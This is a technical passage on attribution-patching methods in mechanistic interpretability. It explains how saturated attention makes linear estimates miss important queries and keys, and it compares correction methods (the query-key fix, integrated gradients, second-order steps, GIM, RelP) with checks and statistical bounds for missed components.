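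*Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a test. Its method recomputes the softmax exactly for edges inside a head, which run from a query, key or value to the head's output. It keeps the ordinary gradient for edges between layers, so the connection from a previous-token head to an induction head's key stays uncorrected. Each query edge also covers less than a query node, because it replaces the query only in its dot product with one key.

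In GPT-2 Small and Llama-3-8B, circuits that distinguish token positions reproduced the full model's answers with far fewer edges than circuits that ignore positions. But the new method introduced positions and the exact softmax together, so this comparison doesn't isolate how much the softmax contributed.

Edin and colleagues also score edges, using a softened softmax in the backward pass. This changes the gradients that reach upstream components but doesn't recompute attention for each edge. At the edge level, Zhang and Wang test only their own second-order correction.

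### Is the downstream response the main source of error?

The induction head's softmax is part of the network downstream of the previous-token head. Zhang and Wang claim more broadly that the downstream response causes most of the error in attribution patching. If this holds for queries and keys, the fix corrects the smaller part of their error.

They argue that the quadratic term that attribution patching drops depends on the curvature of the whole path from the patched activation to the metric. A neuron's signal passes through many linear operations, such as additions to the residual stream, which don't amplify the curvature of the neuron's own activation function. Interactions between later layers add curvature that a local calculation can't capture. They say this explains why network and local curvature differ by a factor of 2 to 66 and have a correlation of only 0.04.

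#### What the curvature comparison covers

The local curvature in this comparison is the second derivative of an MLP neuron's activation function, measured at the neuron's input. Write $f$ for the activation function, $z$ for its input and $G$ for the metric as a function of the neuron's output. The chain rule gives

$$\frac{d^2 G(f(z))}{dz^2} = G'\, f''(z) + G''\, f'(z)^2.$$

The first term contains the local curvature and the second contains the curvature of the downstream network. Zhang and Wang compare the left-hand side with $f''(z)$ alone, without the factor $G'$, which is the gradient at the neuron's output and varies widely between neurons. The correlation could therefore be weak even if the downstream network were linear. As written, their local correction, $\tfrac{1}{2} f''(z)\,\delta^2$, also omits $G'$, which may explain part of its error of more than 750%.

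Other results in the same paper suggest that the neuron's own nonlinearity matters a great deal. Zhang and Wang scored neurons both before and after the activation function. Replacing a neuron's input with its noise value has the same true effect as replacing its output, so only the estimates can differ.

| Model | Median error, neuron inputs | Median error, neuron outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 35.2% | 4.3% |
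| Pythia-2.8B | 35.4% | 6.2% |

For Pythia-410M, the two medians come from different numbers of measurements, so the comparison isn't exact. Still, most of the typical error disappears when the estimate no longer linearises the activation function. Kramár and colleagues define their neuron nodes after the activation function for this reason.

A nonlinearity can cause most of the error even when its curvature is a poor predictor of that error. In the GELU example, the quadratic term at −4 changes the estimate by −0.034, while the actual change is 1.95. Evaluating the function at both endpoints gives the correct change, and the query-key fix does this for the softmax.

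#### What this means for queries and keys

Zhang and Wang's attention nodes are head outputs, not queries or keys. They come after the softmax, and the next operation, multiplication by $W_O$, is linear. The error for these nodes must therefore come from further downstream. In an appendix, they make the related point that a head is linear in its values when the attention weights are fixed, but not when queries or keys vary.

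Their results for head outputs indicate how much error the fix may leave, because the corrected estimate for a query uses the same gradient at the head's output. Across 14 combinations of model and task, the average error for the five most important heads ranged from 7% to 69% of the spread in true effects. It was 15–22% on sentences about who receives an object and 42–69% on factual prompts. These figures don't apply directly to queries, because patching a query changes the head's output differently than fully swapping that output between prompts.

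Errors of this size make the corrected estimates unreliable as measurements, but they usually distort a ranking less than an estimate that is 100 times too small. Head 4.11 fell 20 places, but a researcher who verifies the top 30 heads would still check it.

The remaining error may also depend on the layer. Zhang and Wang estimated how quickly the curvature changes along a patch to a head's output. In GPT-2, the median estimate fell from 0.065 in the first layer to 0.0001 in the last, where less of the network lies downstream. This suggests that the fix leaves the least error for queries and keys in late layers. Gemma-2-2B showed no such trend, so the pattern may not hold in other models.

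It remains untested whether the softmax or the downstream network causes more of the error for queries and keys. The total error divides exactly into two parts:

$$I - \hat I = \big(I - \hat I_{\text{fix}}\big) + \big(\hat I_{\text{fix}} - \hat I\big)$$

The first part is the error from linearising everything after the head's softmax, and the second is the error from linearising the softmax itself. In the three-token example, the first part is zero because the example assumes a linear response downstream, and the second is −2.95. To calculate both parts for a real model, a researcher needs only the two estimates and one activation patching run per node. Kramár and colleagues had all three numbers for the queries and keys in their Pythia experiments, but they didn't report this split.

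## Other ways to estimate effects through saturated attention

The query-key fix avoids the softmax's gradient. Several other methods use the gradient but compute it at more points, add a correction, or change the backward pass. The earlier example, with a single patched key, shows how they differ. The clean attention weight is 0.999 and the noise key lowers the score by 10, so the true change in the weight is −0.956.

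| Method | Estimated change in weight | Backward passes for this one node |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | −0.010 | 1 |
| One second-order correction | −0.060 | 2 |
| Softmax at temperature 2 in the backward pass | −0.149 | 1 |
| Gradients averaged at five midpoints | −0.964 | 5 |
| Five second-order steps | −0.992 | 10 |
| Attention weights held constant | 0 | 1 |
| Query-key fix | −0.956 | 1 |

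Averaging and repeated correction come close to the true effect because they sample the steep part of the sigmoid between the clean and corrupted ends. The sigmoid is nearly flat at the clean end, so a method that uses only that end gets little information about the effect.

### Averaging gradients along a path

Integrated gradients replaces the gradient at the clean activation with the average gradient along the straight line from there to the noise activation. Multiplying this average by the change in activation gives exactly the change in the metric, by the fundamental theorem of calculus. In practice, researchers estimate this average from the gradients at a few points.

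At the five midpoints in the example, the score has fallen by 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. The slopes there are 0.003, 0.019, 0.113, 0.249 and 0.098, and their average times −10 is −0.964. The method also works for a complete flip from 0.999 to 0.001, because the middle point lies on the steepest part of the curve. Five midpoints then give −1.02, while the true change is −0.998. The points must be close enough together, however. If the score falls by 30 instead of 10, five midpoints give −0.70 and ten give −1.01, while the true change is −0.999.

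Giving each component its own path takes a lot of computation. Zhang and Wang use this version as a baseline, moving one attention head's output at a time through ten points. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, so each prompt takes 10,240 forward and backward passes. They estimate the total at 25 GPU-days per task.

If a backward pass counts as two forward passes, integrated gradients uses 30 times as much compute as activation patching, which would finish the same task in about 20 GPU-hours. For a single node, integrated gradients is therefore slower and only approximates the effect that activation patching measures exactly.

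### Moving every component at once

EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients) reduces the compute the method needs by changing all activations together. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) describes the version for nodes. This version blends the two prompts' inputs in several proportions, runs the model forward and backward on each blend, and averages each node's gradient over these runs. It then multiplies that average by the node's change in activation between the runs on the two unblended prompts. Ten blends take ten forward and ten backward passes per prompt, however many nodes there are.

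A node's activation may not change in equal steps even when the input does, so this formula isn't strictly an integral. A stricter version, conductance, multiplies each gradient by the change in activation over that step. Arora and colleagues found that the two agree closely in practice.

The bigger difference is that EAP-IG moves all components together, which, as Zhang and Wang point out, mixes interactions between them into each component's score. This matters a lot for queries and keys.

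Suppose the noise prompt changes both mentions of "Nadia" to "Clara". The induction head that attends from the second "Nadia" to "Petrov" still attends to "Petrov" on the noise prompt, because its query and key match equally well on both prompts. Patching only the query or only the key breaks the match and lowers the score, say by 10 in each case.

If the query and key move together in straight lines, the score after a fraction $t$ of the way has fallen by $20t(1-t)$. It drops by 5 at the halfway point and then recovers. Moving the query lowers the score in the first half, because the key still mostly encodes "Nadia", and raises it in the second half. The two halves contribute −0.064 and +0.064 to the estimated change in weight, so EAP-IG gives the query an attribution of zero, although patching it alone changes the weight by −0.956. Adding more points doesn't fix this, because the true integral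 along that path is zero.

EAP-GP, which Lin Zhang and colleagues presented at NeurIPS 2025, is another variant of edge attribution patching aimed specifically at saturation. Zhang and Wang list it among the methods that improve faithfulness in circuit discovery. Faithfulness is tested on a whole set of components, so improving it doesn't establish that the score for any one query or key is accurate.

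### Adding curvature

Zhang and Wang's correction adds the quadratic term of the Taylor expansion, $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^{\mathsf T} H \delta$, for the whole network downstream of the patched component. The matrix $H$ would be far too large to build for many components, but the correction needs only the product $H\delta$. The code computes the gradient and records the steps of that computation, then differentiates the dot product of the gradient with $\delta$ to get $H\delta$. On three models, the correction took 2.8 to 2.9 times as long as attribution patching.

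One such correction barely improves the estimate when attention is saturated. Every derivative of the sigmoid contains the factor $p(1-p)$, which is 0.000999 in the example, so the estimate only reaches −0.060.

Splitting the patch into steps works much better. Each step uses a gradient and second-order term computed at its own starting point on the path, and the error bound falls with the square of the number of steps. Five steps give −0.992 but take ten backward passes. With the same number of passes, averaging the gradient at ten midpoints gives −0.957, which is closer to the true effect. Zhang and Wang compared the two methods on nine tasks with real models, using ten backward passes for each. The methods tied on seven tasks, and the second-order steps did better on the other two.

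The table gives the average error for the five most important heads in four of their 14 combinations of model and task:

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five steps | Integrated gradients, ten points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, who receives an object | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, who receives an object | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | not run |
| Pythia-410M, who receives an object | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
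| Pythia-410M, factual prompts | 68.7% | 65.6% | 64.4% | 63.9% |

In the third row, a single correction doubles the error because the patch is so large that the quadratic curve overshoots. This can happen with any large patch. For head 4.11 in GPT-2 Small, one correction raised the rank from 27th to 12th and the estimate from 0.174 to 0.404, still well short of the true effect of 0.765.

The last two rows are puzzling because integrated gradients along a head's own path should approach the exact effect as the number of points grows. On Pythia-410M's object sentences, the error was 17.3% with ten points and 18.5% with 35. An error that doesn't shrink with more points probably doesn't come from the shape of the curve between them. The estimate and the measurement may be for slightly different interventions, but Zhang and Wang don't resolve this. This uncertainty also makes their high error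 rates for ordinary attribution patching on factual prompts weaker evidence of downstream nonlinearity than they appear.

The correction saves compute only if many nodes share the same passes. If the code computes it separately for each node, it needs two backward passes, while activation patching needs one forward pass. For large models, Zhang and Wang report 2.4 to 28.7 GPU-hours per task, compared with roughly 20 for activation patching.

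They describe a way to do this by differentiating with respect to all components at once and taking each component's part of $H\delta$. But this shared correction includes each component's interactions with all the others. Suppose the metric is $a \times b$, and both factors are 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the noise prompt. Patching $a$ alone changes the metric by −1, and attribution patching estimates this exactly. The shared correction adds half of the interaction between $a$ and $b$, so the estimate for $a$ becomes −0.5. An attention score is a product of this kind, so a shared correction could make the estimates for a query and its key less accurate. Zhang and Wang tested the outputs of attention heads, so their results don't show how often this happens.

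### Attention self-repair and GIM

GIM (Gradient Interaction Modifications), from Edin and colleagues, changes the backward pass instead. It was motivated by what they call attention self-repair, which is easy to confuse with saturation. Self-repair can occur when a head attends to several tokens whose values carry similar information. In their example, three tokens have attention weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and values of 1, 1 and 0. Removing either of the first two attention scores shifts its weight to the other token, so the head's output stays at 1. Removing both changes the output.

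The gradient on each score is also zero here, even though a weight of 0.5 is far from saturation. Edin and colleagues prove that the gradient stays small whenever all tokens with appreciable weight contribute equally.

Activation patching of a single node would also find almost no effect here, so a score near zero is not a false negative. Edin and colleagues object to the measure itself. They borrow Judea Pearl's example of two soldiers who shoot a prisoner, where either shot alone would have been fatal. Stopping one soldier wouldn't save the prisoner, but it would be odd to conclude that neither was responsible.

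GIM is therefore designed to estimate the effect of changing several scores together. It leaves the forward pass unchanged. In the backward pass, it recomputes the softmax with the scores divided by a temperature $T$ above 1, which spreads the attention more evenly, and computes the gradient at these more even weights. Edin and colleagues chose this rule empirically, because it approximated joint removal well and gave faithful explanations.

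A slightly modified version of the illustration shows what the rule does. The third token has a weight of 0.001, the first two tokens split the rest equally, and their scores then drop by 10, with $T = 2$.

| Change in the head's output | One score lowered | Both scores lowered |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | −0.001 | −0.956 |
| Attribution patching | −0.005 | −0.010 |
| With GIM's softmax | −0.054 | −0.107 |

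GIM's estimate is 54 times too large for a single change and nine times too small for the joint change. GIM ranks the two tokens higher, as intended, but it estimates neither effect well.

When one score changes, the query-key fix gives the exact answer, −0.001, because it includes the redistribution of attention. AtP\* therefore accounts for the softmax's normalisation.

#### What softening does to a saturated head

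Softening also strengthens the gradient when one token has nearly all the weight. With two tokens, a temperature of 2 turns weights of 0.999 and 0.001 into 0.969 and 0.031 in the backward pass, which raises the slope from 0.001 to 0.030. Differentiating the softened softmax brings in a factor of $1/T$, here 0.5, so the estimate for a fall of 10 is −10 × 0.030 × 0.5, or about −0.149.

Code can easily lose that factor. Arora and colleagues write the rule as the derivative of the softened softmax at $T = 2$, which keeps the factor. Code that instead puts the softened weights into the usual gradient formula would drop it and return −0.297. The factor can affect rankings because it doubles the estimates for a head's queries and keys but not for its values. Anyone using GIM should check whether their code keeps it.

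The estimate also depends on the number of other tokens, although the true change does not. If 100 other tokens share the remaining 0.001 equally, softening moves much more weight to them and the estimate becomes −0.91. With 1,000 tokens it is −1.25. The estimate is accurate at around 100 tokens only by coincidence.

GIM also treats the divisor in layer normalisation as a constant and halves the gradient at multiplications. Edin and colleagues justify the halving with an example in which a query and a key come from the same input. The input is 3, the query is 12 and the key is 15, so the product of the query and key is 180. Setting the input to zero changes the product by 180, but the ordinary gradient estimates 360 because it counts the change once through the query and again through the key.

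That reasoning doesn't apply when only the query or only the key changes. GIM halves the gradient once at the product of queries and keys and again at the product of attention weights and values. For the single patched key, the full method therefore changes the estimate from −0.149 to −0.037.

### Why GIM wins one comparison and loses another

Edin and colleagues report that GIM achieved the best results on the circuit localisation track of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. However, Zhang and Wang report that it was significantly worse than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks. On GPT-2 Small's object sentences, GIM raised the error from 18.1% to 54.7%.

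The two tests measure different things. Zhang and Wang compare each head's score with the effect of patching that head alone. The benchmark takes a ranking, keeps the top components and replaces all the others at once with their noise-prompt values, then measures how much of the behaviour remains. It repeats this for sets of different sizes and combines the results into one score. If two components do the same job, a ranking based on single effects may put both near the bottom, in which case the benchmark replaces both and the behaviour breaks.

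Arora and colleagues' results on this benchmark support the explanation. They tested many methods on 12 combinations of model and task, with whole attention heads and MLP layers as the nodes. Higher scores are better, and a random ranking scores about 0.25.

| Ranking method | Average score, validation set |
|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 0.46 |
| Integrated gradients over all nodes, 5 points | 0.82 |
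| Integrated gradients over all nodes, 10 points | 1.30 |
| Integrated gradients over all nodes, 30 points | 1.29 |
| GIM | 1.31 |
| Activation patching of each node, noising | 1.15 |
| Matryoshka Attribution | 2.06 |

Activation patching gives the exact single-node effects, yet it scores lower than GIM. (The 1.15 is the mean of its 12 separate results.) A method can therefore score higher on this benchmark by departing from the true effect. This means a high score isn't evidence that a method estimates activation patching well, and a method that matches activation patching poorly may still be useful for finding circuits.

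In their comparison, Zhang and Wang describe their version of GIM as removing a "self-repair gradient term" from the softmax's backward pass, which isn't quite the same as raising the temperature. In a separate test on Pythia-410M with 20 prompts, GIM lowered the error for attention heads from 4.4% to 2.6%, but raised it for the five most important heads on factual prompts. GIM may help with typical heads while distorting the largest effects. The halving rule could contribute to this distortion, because it also shrinks effects that pass through the values of later heads, where the ordinary gradient needs no correction.

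It's unclear whether GIM's softened softmax explains its success on the benchmark. AttnLRP, a method with a similar halving rule and an unmodified softmax gradient, averages 1.32 in the same comparison. Edin and colleagues say they can't establish that countering self-repair caused the improvement, since the temperature also changes the gradient in other ways. In their tests of which input tokens matter, softening helped most models but sometimes made results worse for Qwen-2.5 1.5B.

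#### Learning the ranking directly

Matryoshka Attribution, proposed by Arora and colleagues, learns a ranking of components for the kind of test the benchmark uses. Each component has a learned score. At each training step, the method picks a random number of components to keep and uses the scores to set how far each component moves from its clean computation towards its noise value. It then adjusts the scores so that the model keeps its original behaviour. All the components are partly patched during training, so the gradient comes from many points between the two prompts. With plain gradient descent, the first update is on average a weighted form of integrated gradients.

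With edges as the components, Matryoshka Attribution scored 5.6 on the benchmark's hidden test set, and the next best entry scored 1.95. But its lead depends on the measure. Arora and colleagues also propose a measure that gives more weight to small sets of components that preserve the model's answer. On that measure, with nodes as the components, Matryoshka Attribution scored 0.48 and integrated gradients with ten points scored 0.47.

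These results are only indirect evidence about missed queries and keys, because the nodes are whole heads, whose scores the query-key fix doesn't change. On the eight tasks with results for both methods, AtP\* matches ordinary AtP on five, beats it on two and loses on one. Arora and colleagues also found that the weaker gradient methods disagree with Matryoshka Attribution about MLP layers, but not about attention heads. So misjudged heads don't explain most of the gap between 0.46 and 2.06.

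Zhang and Wang's benchmark tests come somewhat closer. They scored edges one at a time, which avoids the shared correction's interactions. Their graph for GPT-2 has 32,491 edges, which is the count when every head has separate query, key and value inputs. Five second-order steps beat both ordinary edge attribution patching and EAP-IG in five of six combinations of model and task. On GPT-2's object sentences, the second-order method scored 2.24, compared with 1.19 for ordinary edge attribution patching and 1.83 for EAP-IG. The results don't separate edges into queries and keys from the rest, so it is unknown how much of the gain comes from attention.

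### Holding attention weights constant

Some methods treat the attention weights as fixed numbers in the backward pass, so no gradient passes back through the softmax and saturation can't distort the scores. RelP (relevance patching) does this and also uses simplified rules for normalisation, activation functions and multiplications.

However, under these rules the estimate for every query and key, including the example's key, is zero at any attention weight. An earlier component that matters only because it shapes a later head's key, such as the previous-token head in an induction pair, also gets zero for that contribution. A researcher can therefore use these rules to get a consistent account of what information moves through the model, given where the heads attend, but not to explain why they attend there.

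Arora and colleagues restored the ordinary gradient through queries and keys in RelP. Its average on the benchmark rose from 0.72 to 0.85, but the effect varied widely. On sentences about who receives an object, the score rose from 0.25 to 1.41 for GPT-2 Small and fell from 1.11 to 0.41 for Llama-3.1-8B. Leaving out the attention scores can hide a large part of a circuit, but including an unreliable gradient through them can also make the estimates worse.

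### Attributing the attention score instead

Another method is to stop before the softmax and explain only what produced the attention score. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic used this method in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (2025) to address a limitation of their earlier attribution graphs, which trace how interpretable features inside a model influence one another. Those graphs held the attention weights constant, so they left out why a head attended where it did, which was central to the computation for many prompts.

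If the residual stream at the query's position is a sum of parts $u_m$, and at the key's position a sum of parts $w_n$, the score splits exactly into pairs:

$$s = \sum_m \sum_n \frac{(W_Q u_m) \cdot (W_K w_n)}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

Kamath and colleagues use features from sparse autoencoders, networks trained to break an activation into a small number of interpretable parts, and add terms for biases and for what the features fail to capture. If the model normalises the residual stream first, they approximate that step linearly. The calculation does not involve the softmax, so saturation does not affect the result. In the earlier induction example, the previous-token head contributes 8 units of the score, and a method of this kind would give 8 whether the attention weight is 0.5 or 0.9999.

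For the output, Kamath and colleagues hold each head's attention weight constant and separately calculate how much the head carries from one feature to another. A researcher can start from an important connection, find the heads that carry it, and then list the pairs of features that produce their scores.

They applied this to Claude 3.5 Haiku on a text that mentions visiting Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt". The model continues it with "Sally". The heads that carry the name attend to it partly because features at that position represent the name of an aunt or uncle. When they scaled those features down only where the heads' attention scores use them, the model predicted generic aunts' names instead.

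That intervention had to cover roughly 3–10% of the model's heads. Fewer than half as many were enough when the other heads' attention was frozen, and Kamath and colleagues suspect that later heads compensate when it isn't. For the same reason, patching the key of just one of these heads might show little effect, even with an exact method.

A pair of features can contribute a large share of an attention score and still have little effect on the attention weight. For example, if a head attends to two tokens and gives one a weight of 0.999, removing a pair that contributes 3 units to that token's score still leaves a weight of 0.98. The effect depends on the scores of the competing tokens, and Kamath and colleagues say they can't yet identify the important competition without inspecting it by hand. For a specific patch, the effect can be estimated by putting the changed score through the softmax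 with all the others, as the query-key fix and its edge version do.

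## Checking a run for components that are still missed

Any of these estimates can still rank an important query or key too low, so a run also needs checks on the nodes that nobody would otherwise measure. Some checks reuse numbers that the query-key fix has already produced, and the rest need extra forward passes.

### Comparing the two estimates

The first step is to compute both the ordinary and the corrected estimate for every query and key. This adds almost no computation, because both come from the same forward and backward passes. The next step is to sort the nodes by the absolute difference between the two estimates. The ratio is a worse guide because it can be huge when both estimates are too small to matter.

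The query in the three-token example, with estimates of −0.041 and −2.99, would be near the top of this list. If the corrected estimate is much larger in magnitude, the softmax in the node's own head has caused ordinary attribution patching to underestimate the node. If the ordinary estimate is larger, the patch has probably moved attention from a steep part of the softmax curve to a flat part. For keys, it helps to keep each query's contribution as well as the sum, because contributions of opposite sign can cancel.

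A short list means linearising the softmax did little harm on these prompts. A long list is a reason to redo any earlier analysis of the same prompts that didn't use the fix.

### Measuring how far attention moves

If patching a query or key leaves its head's attention weights unchanged, the true effect is zero. Therefore, only queries and keys that change these weights when patched could matter.

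Kramár and colleagues used the largest change in any single weight to colour their rank plots. On long prompts, this measure can understate the effect of a query patch. Suppose a patch lowers the weights of 600 tokens by 0.0005 each and raises those of 600 others by the same amount. No weight changes by more than 0.0005, but 0.3 of the head's attention has moved. Half the sum of the absolute changes gives this total. For a patched key, the two measures agree at each query, because all the other weights move in the opposite direction to the patched token's weight.

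### Choosing which nodes to patch

The next step is to run the usual activation patching on the top $K$ nodes by corrected estimate, and then to patch the nodes below rank $K$ that move a lot of attention, for example more than a tenth of the head's weight. If there are too many of these to measure, you can patch the ones that move the most attention and a random sample of the others.

If none of 300 nodes chosen at random from the unmeasured ones has a large effect, then with 95% confidence fewer than about 1% of the unmeasured nodes do. If there are 5,000 unmeasured nodes, that still allows for up to about 50 missed nodes.

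In Pythia-12B, the name pair has 14,400 query and key nodes from the first difference onward. Verifying the top 1,000, the 200 others that change attention the most, and 300 chosen at random takes 1,500 forward passes, about a tenth of the number needed to measure all the nodes.

Measuring the top-ranked components can't replace measuring the random sample. Zhang and colleagues measured the MLP neurons in Gemma-2-9B that had the largest estimates and calculated the median error. To correct the estimates for the other neurons, they shifted them all by that amount. On two of three tasks, this nearly doubled the average error of those estimates.

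### Interpreting the four readings

Each node that the researcher patches now has four readings. The table covers nodes whose ordinary estimate is near zero, since these are at risk of being missed.

| Explanation | Ordinary estimate | Corrected estimate | Attention change | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saturation in the node's own head | Near zero | Large | Large | Large |
| Saturation in a later head | Near zero | Near zero | Large | Large |
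| Cancelling effects | Near zero | Near zero | Large | Clearly larger than both estimates |
| Redundant values | Near zero | Near zero | Large | Near zero |
| True irrelevance | Near zero | Near zero | Small | Near zero |

The three middle rows look the same until someone measures the true effect, which is why the sample should favour nodes that move attention.

If the true effect is large, GradDrop's separate estimates, each with a different layer blocked, can help find why the node was missed. If the node's effects cancel, blocking the right layer removes one side of the cancellation and makes the estimate much larger. If the node's only route to the output runs through a saturated later head, the estimate stays near zero whichever layer is blocked.

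If the true effect is near zero despite a large change in attention, the size of the change in the head's output shows why. A small change means that the tokens' values are redundant, as in the self-repair that Edin and colleagues describe. Patching the keys of all the tokens that carry the same information will then show whether the head depends on them jointly. If the output changes a lot but the metric doesn't, the rest of the model isn't using the head's output, at least for this metric, so this is also a case of true irrelevance.

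### Bounding the largest missed effect

A random sample bounds the number of important nodes that remain, but not the size of their effects. Kramár and colleagues describe a test for effect size that patches random sets of nodes together, so each forward pass provides some information about every node.

In each run, the researcher picks each node independently with a small probability $p$, gives those nodes their noise-prompt values, and records the change in the metric. After many runs, the researcher estimates node $n$'s effect by taking the average change in the runs that included $n$ and subtracting the average change in the runs that didn't. Picking only from nodes outside the top $K$ keeps the large known effects from adding noise to the estimates.

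The test then asks whether the data rule out an effect of size $\theta$ or more. For each node it computes

$$t_n = \frac{\theta - \left|\bar I_n^{+} - \bar I_n^{-}\right|}{\sqrt{(s_n^{+})^2/m_n^{+} + (s_n^{-})^2/m_n^{-}}},$$

where $\bar I$, $s$ and $m$ are the mean, standard deviation and number of runs with the node (+) and without it (−). This is a one-sided Welch test, a form of the t-test that allows the two groups to differ in size and variance. The null hypothesis is the reverse of the usual one: it assumes that a large effect exists, and rejecting it means that the effect is smaller than $\theta$. The largest p-value among the unverified nodes applies to the whole group. The bound is the smallest $\theta$ for which that p-value is still below the chosen level, such as 0.01 for 99% confidence.

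Suppose $p$ is 0.01, there are 10,000 runs, and the measured changes have a standard deviation of 0.5. Each node is in about 100 runs, so the standard error of its estimated effect is about 0.05. A node with an estimated effect of 0.02 has a 99% bound of 0.14. But among nearly 28,000 nodes, chance alone will give some node an estimate of about 0.20, which raises the bound for the group to about 0.32. Halving that bound would take 40,000 runs, more than it would take to measure all 28,800 attention nodes of the name pair directly.

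The method saves more computation when there are many prompt pairs. Each run draws one pair at random, so the number of runs doesn't have to grow in proportion to the number of pairs, whereas exhaustive patching repeats every measurement on every pair. The bound then applies to the size of a node's average effect across pairs. If a node raises the metric on half the pairs and lowers it on the other half, its average effect can be near zero, and the bound won't detect it.

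#### What the bound assumes

The test assumes that the measured changes are roughly normally distributed and not skewed. Kramár and colleagues inspected the data and found that this tended to hold, but they suggest that a bootstrap test, which resamples the runs instead of assuming a distribution, may be more reliable.

It also assumes that effects roughly add up when several nodes change together. If pairs of nodes interact, the estimate for a node is off by $p$ times the sum of its interactions with the others. Interactions that reduce the joint effect are dangerous because they can make the bound too low. Suppose patching any one of 50 nodes breaks the behaviour completely, and patching a second does no further damage. At $p = 0.01$, there is a 39% chance that at least one of the other 49 is already in the set, so on average the test measures only 61% of a node's true effect. At $p = 0.03$,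 it measures 22%.

Kramár and colleagues set $p$ to 0.01 and 0.03 after finding that larger values consistently did worse, and they left smaller values to future work. Long prompts would probably need smaller values. Chinchilla 70B has over ten million queries and keys on a 1,024-token prompt, so even 0.01 would patch about 100,000 at once. A smaller $p$ puts each node in fewer runs, so the researcher needs more runs to compensate.

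The paper's description of the test has two errors. The pseudocode for the standard deviation subtracts the squared mean from the sum of squares only once, when it should subtract it once per run. This inflates the standard deviation and loosens the bound. The appendix also describes a search for the largest $\theta$ that passes, but the search should be for the smallest, as the main text says.

#### How the bound behaved

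Kramár and colleagues plotted the bound for nodes outside AtP\*'s top 1,024 at confidence levels of 90%, 99% and 99.9%. On a single prompt pair, the bound reflected the largest false negative reasonably early. On a set of prompt pairs with no large false negative, the bound kept falling as they added runs, and calculating it took far less computation than verifying 1,024 nodes on every pair.

If the bound stops falling, an important node may remain among the unverified nodes. The node with the largest p-value is the natural one to patch next. If patching shows that its effect is real, the researcher can move it to the verified set and draw fresh samples to bound the effects of the remaining nodes.

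### Zhang and Wang's reliability score

Zhang and Wang propose a warning sign that doesn't require any activation patching. Their reliability score compares the second-order term of the Taylor expansion with the first-order estimate:

$$\tilde R = \frac{\left|\delta^{\mathsf T} H \delta\right|}{2\,|\hat I|}$$

A score well below 1 suggests that the estimate is stable. Around 1, the omitted term is as large as the estimate itself.

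In the sigmoid example with a clean weight of 0.999, the second-order term is −0.050 and the first-order estimate is −0.010. The score is therefore about 5, which correctly flags the node, even though adding the second-order term barely improves the estimate. The actual error is about 95 times the first-order estimate, so the score does not indicate how large the error is.

For a single key and a linear response downstream, the slope of the sigmoid cancels out of the score, which leaves

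$$\tilde R = \frac{|\Delta s|\,|1 - 2a|}{2},$$

where $a$ is the clean weight and $\Delta s$ is the change in the attention score. In a saturated head this is simply half the change in the score. Any key that shifts it by more than about 0.6 exceeds the threshold of 0.3, including keys in heads so saturated that the shift barely moves any attention. At a clean weight of 0.5 the formula gives zero, even though the linear estimate for a fall of 10 is five times too large. So for queries and keys, a high score is best read together with the attention change.

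#### Measured accuracy

Zhang and Wang tested the score on 3,600 attention heads and MLP neurons in Pythia-410M to see how well it detected estimates with a relative error above 50%. At a threshold of 0.3, the score flagged 40% of the components, with 89% recall and 36% precision. These figures imply that about 580 components had errors that large. The score flagged about 520 of them, missed about 60, and wrongly flagged about 900 others. Flagging at random would have had a precision of about 16%.

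The attention nodes in this test were head outputs, so the 89% doesn't apply to queries and keys. The share of flagged components also varies between tests. In another analysis of the same model, the threshold of 0.3 flagged only 7%.

The score did flag head 4.11 in GPT-2 Small, which attribution patching badly underestimates, with a value of 1.32.

Scoring a single node takes more computation than measuring its true effect. For queries and keys, the gap between the ordinary and corrected estimates gives better information about the softmax than the score does. The score could be more useful for the step that the query-key fix leaves linear. A researcher could set $\delta$ to the exact change in the head's output caused by the patched query and use the corrected estimate as the denominator. A high score would then suggest a problem downstream of the head. Zhang and Wang didn't test this version.

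### Learning corrections from a few exact patches

Guided-AP, which Zhang and colleagues published in October 2026, uses exact measurements to improve the estimates for unmeasured nodes. On a single prompt, it allows 256 measurements per layer. It uses 64 of them for a pilot sample drawn evenly from eight groups of components, ranked by the size of their estimates. It uses the other 192 to measure the components with the largest remaining estimates. It then shifts the estimate for every unmeasured node by the median error in the pilot sample.

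Applying the same median-based shift to every unmeasured node lowers the average error for neurons, because their errors often share a sign. But it is unlikely to reveal a missed query or key. A false negative caused by saturation has an unusually large error, and such outliers have little effect on the median.

Another version uses earlier prompts to learn a separate correction for each component. This looks more promising for saturation because a head that saturates on one prompt will often saturate on similar ones. Zhang and colleagues tested it on attention heads with 1,600 exact measurements spread over 50 prompts. The corrections reduced the error by 75–79% for effects averaged over many factual prompts, but increased the error by 52% in Qwen2.5-7B on sentences about who receives an object.

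The method is of limited use against false negatives because it measures only the heads with the largest estimates on each prompt, about 32 in this test. A head whose estimate is always too small is never measured, so its estimate is never corrected. On factual prompts, only 13–18% of heads had a correction. Choosing some heads at random, or by attention change when the nodes are queries and keys, would address this, but nobody appears to have tried it.

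Zhang and colleagues project that learning the corrected averages saves computation overall only after roughly 500 to 2,700 prompts. For analyses with fewer prompts, verifying more nodes is better.

### Which variant to run

Kramár and colleagues recommend a different variant for each setting, with the caveat that each is "probably" the best choice.

| Nodes and prompts | Recommended method |
|---|---|
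| Attention nodes or neurons, one prompt pair | AtP\* |
| Attention nodes, many prompt pairs | Attribution patching with the query-key fix |
| Neurons, many prompt pairs | Ordinary attribution patching |
| Whole layers or groups of layers | Activation patching |

Whole layers are usually few enough to measure directly, and a linear estimate is less trustworthy for such large changes. If there are still too many to patch, for example on a long prompt, Kramár and colleagues suggest patching fixed blocks of nodes on a single pair, then searching the blocks with the largest effects. For many pairs, they suggest using the random sets described above and treating the estimated effects as a ranking.

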